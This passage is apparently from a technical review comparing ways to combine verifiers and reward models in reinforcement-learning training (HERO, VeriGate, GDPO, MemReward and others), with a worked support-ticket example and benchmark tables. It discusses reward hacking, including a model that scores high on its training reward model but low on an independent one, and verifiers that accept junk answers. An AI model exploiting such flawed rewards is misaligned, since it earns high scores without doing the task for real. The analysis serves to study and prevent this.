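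The division can reverse what the assistant learns. Suppose terse fixes solve 20% of a hard type of ticket and warm replies solve none, but the reward model gives every warm reply the same high score and every terse one the same low score. With four replies of each style, all eight fail 41% of the time. The average advantages are then as follows.

| Training rule | Style with the higher average advantage | Lead |
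|---|---|---|
| HERO, α = β = 0.05, no division | Terse | 0.10 |
| HERO, α = β = 0.05, with division | Warm | 0.43 |
| HERO, α = β = 0.001, with division | Warm | 0.29 |

With the division, warm replies also have the advantage in groups with any other mix of the two styles. Training would therefore push the assistant toward a style that never solves these tickets, even with a tiny α, and it would lose 20 percentage points when the bound allows only 10.

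This requires a reward model that scores the wrong kind of failure higher, and AceMath seems better than that. At one training step, in the median group with both correct and incorrect answers, it had a 92% chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one. But in about 14% of these groups, it did little better than chance. The same test is impossible for groups where every answer fails, which is where the reward model has the most influence.

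Removing the division by the group's standard deviation could fix this, but it can also stop a model from learning part of its task. In a *GDPO* experiment that rewarded both correct tool calls and correct formatting, none of the outputs from the model trained without the division had the right format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. *CoRPO* (2025) changes the baseline instead. It subtracts either the group's average reward or the lowest reward a correct answer can get, whichever is higher. With HERO's rewards and no division, an all-fail group would get advantages between −1.00 and −0.90, so training wouldn't directly reinforce any failed answer.

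### Using the reward model only when every answer fails

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, switches explicitly between a verifier and a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. If a group of answers contains both passes and fails, VeriGate uses only the verifier. If every answer fails, it uses the process reward model. If every answer passes, it uses neither, whereas HERO still trains on differences in its reward model's scores.

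Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the group's standard deviation. The reward model therefore has full influence on exactly the prompts where the verifier's results can't contradict its scores.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every step's credit, or multiplying all credits by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. As with GRPO's constant offsets, this doesn't protect against a preference for one kind of answer over another. Summing later scores may also reward length when step scores are positive, because the early steps of a ten-step failure get more credit than those of an equally good three-step failure.

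The gate itself clearly matters. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on two of the six tests.

| Training signal | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 15.1 | 39.8 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 3.6 | 14.2 |
| The same reward, only when every answer fails | 25.3 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate | 27.7 | 41.6 |

The reported average improvement of about 20% is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AMC. The average gain over ordinary GRPO was 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation scored 44.4 on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

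Some evidence suggests that VeriGate resists reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, a model trained directly on the combined step scores got 0.51 from the reward model used in training but 0.03 from an independent one. VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14. But the verifier accepted only 1.6% of VeriGate's answers and 1.7% of the other model's, so VeriGate's higher score from the independent reward model didn't come with more solved problems.

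### Paying a bonus only for answers that pass

A developer can also give the second reward only when an answer passes the verifier. *GDPO* tested this with a reward for keeping mathematical answers under 4,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 55.4% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, before this training. Giving the length reward regardless of correctness lowered accuracy to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with the paper's own method. Reducing that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy was 53.3% with GRPO and 57.7% with the paper's method, but more answers ran over the limit.

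This rule keeps passes above fails in every group, but it doesn't fully protect the solve rate. Take again the terse fixes (60% solved, average rating 0.40) and warm replies (50% solved, 0.80). If only solved tickets earn the rating, and ratings within each style don't depend on whether the ticket was solved, the average rewards are

$$0.60\,(1-w)+0.60\cdot0.40\,w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.50\,(1-w)+0.50\cdot0.80\,w$$

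The assistant now switches to warm replies when w exceeds about 0.38, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary blend. The rule makes the reviewers' preference less harmful, but a large enough weight still causes the assistant to solve fewer tickets. The rule also doesn't help when every answer fails.

### Normalising each reward before adding

*GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that neither dominates because of its scale. In the four-reply example, the totals are 0.21 for A, 1.61 for B, 0.31 for C and −2.14 for D. The failed reply C still ranks above the working reply A, but by much less than before.

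A smaller weight on the reward model prevents this. After normalisation, a pass and a fail in the same group differ by at least 2, while any two reward-model scores among G answers differ by at most √(2G). If the verifier's weight is 1, a reward-model weight below

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2G}}$$

therefore keeps every pass above every fail. With eight answers, the limit is 0.5. In an all-fail group, the reward model still supplies the whole signal, scaled by its weight.

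There is fairly good evidence that this improves training when the rewards are ones developers want. On tool-calling tests, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% when trained with GRPO. Its outputs had the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% with GRPO.

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with four rewards and raises the weight of any reward that falls short of its target. That makes sense when one reward is easy to satisfy, such as one for correct formatting. It could be harmful with a biased rating, because low ratings would increase the rating's weight even if the answers were correct.

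### Rubrics checked against human outcome labels

Some tasks have no verifier. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that rewrites questions before they go to a search engine. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 by whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, which a language model applies to every new rewrite. Before training, they compared the rubric scores with held-out expert grades.

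That check compares rubric and expert scores on a small sample. If the scores matched in 80 of 100 cases, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would extend about 8 points either side of 80%. The sample also consists of rewrites from before training, so it can't reveal weaknesses in the rubric that the trained model later exploits.

The reward gives the rubric a weight of 0.15, 0.30 or 0.45 and gives the remaining weight to a graded retrieval score. The table shows how often at least one relevant document appeared in the top three results and what share of groups had rewards that were not all equal.

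| Training reward | Groups with a signal | Success in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| With rubric, weight 0.15 | 44.6% | 74.0% |
| With rubric, weight 0.30 | 43.9% | 73.6% |
| With rubric, weight 0.45 | 44.1% | 73.9% |

The graded score gave over six times as many groups a signal as the pass-or-fail reward, but the model only did as well as it did without rewriting the question. The rubric added two points while barely changing the number of groups with a signal, so what the reward measured mattered, as well as how finely it was graded. The main reported gain, 6 points, is over pass-or-fail training, which did worse than not rewriting the question.

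Two language models from other families, neither used in training, also gave higher scores to answers based on the new rewrites, so the gain doesn't seem to come from exploiting the rubric. But with a weighted sum, a rewrite that scores well on the rubric can earn a higher reward than one that retrieves better documents. Bansal and colleagues warn that a few experts' blind spots could spread through the trained model.

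### Predicting the missing rewards

Running a verifier on every prompt may take too many resources. ABC-Align's GRPO experiment addressed this by mixing verifier and reward-model gradients. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses true rewards for 20% of prompts and predicts the rest. It builds a network that links similar questions to each other and to earlier reasoning and answers, then trains a model to predict from these links whether a new answer is correct. Policy training uses each prediction as an ordinary reward of 0 or 1.

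| Model | 20% true rewards only | MemReward | All true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 |

MemReward reached 96.6% of the scores with full supervision for the smaller model and 97.3% for the larger one. But the larger model reached 95.6% when trained on the 20% of true rewards alone. MemReward closed 69% of the remaining gap to full supervision for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one. On the larger model, its predictions stayed 75% to 77% accurate over 410 training steps, so they didn't deteriorate much as the policy changed.

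Luo and colleagues also randomly flipped predictions when training the smaller model. Flipping 30% of them lowered the average score by 0.7 points, flipping 50% lowered it by 1.0, and flipping 70% lowered it by 10.0. A prediction flipped half the time contains no information about the answer, yet the score would still be about 67.1, which is 4.4 points above training on the true rewards alone. Accurate predictions therefore can't explain most of the gain for this model. It would help to train on the same prompts with random rewards from the start, and to repeat the test on the larger model.

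The test also doesn't measure systematic error. Random flips below 50%, as in ABC-Align's tests, don't reverse which answers look better, but a predictor that consistently favours warm replies can. When only 20% of tickets have true rewards, the predictions have four times as much influence as those rewards on an ordinary policy gradient. If terse fixes solve 10 percentage points more tickets than warm replies, a predictor that puts warm replies ahead by more than 2.5 points would turn the gradient the wrong way.

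### When the verifier is wrong

The designs differ in whether the second signal can overrule the verifier.

| Design | Do passes stay above fails in the same group? | Signal when every answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw scores | Not necessarily | Reward model |
| HERO | Yes, if α + β < 1 | Reward model |
| VeriGate | Yes | Process reward model |
| Bonus only for passes | Yes | None |
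| Normalise, then add | Only with a small enough reward-model weight | Reward model |
| Rubric blend | Not necessarily | Rubric and graded retrieval score |
| MemReward | Only on prompts with true rewards | None |

Ranking every answer that passes the verifier above every answer that fails makes sense if passing answers are nearly always right. The best rules tested by Tao and colleagues met that condition, accepting none of the wrong answers. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. If a verifier accepts an answer that is just an opening brace, as one did in experiments by Huang and colleagues, HERO gives that answer a reward of at least 0.95. The reward model can rank the brace last among the passing answers, but not below a genuine attempt that failed. A weighted sum could rank it below the failed attempt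 if the reward model gives gibberish a low enough score.

If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer while another answer in the group passes, HERO gives the rejected answer a reward of at most 0.05, and training makes it less likely. Training can make that answer more likely only if the whole group fails and the reward model ranks it highly. A script that misses correct fixes more often in terse answers than in chatty ones would therefore still push HERO toward chatty answers. MemReward can spread the same error further, because its predictor learns from the verifier's labels and is then applied to the other 80% of prompts.

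The company can find out whether to trust the script or the reward model by calling customers whose tickets the two disagree on. It could randomly pick 50 tickets that failed the script but got a high reward-model score, and 50 that passed but got a low one. The calls would measure the script's error rate in each group to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the script is usually right or usually wrong when the reward model disagrees with it.
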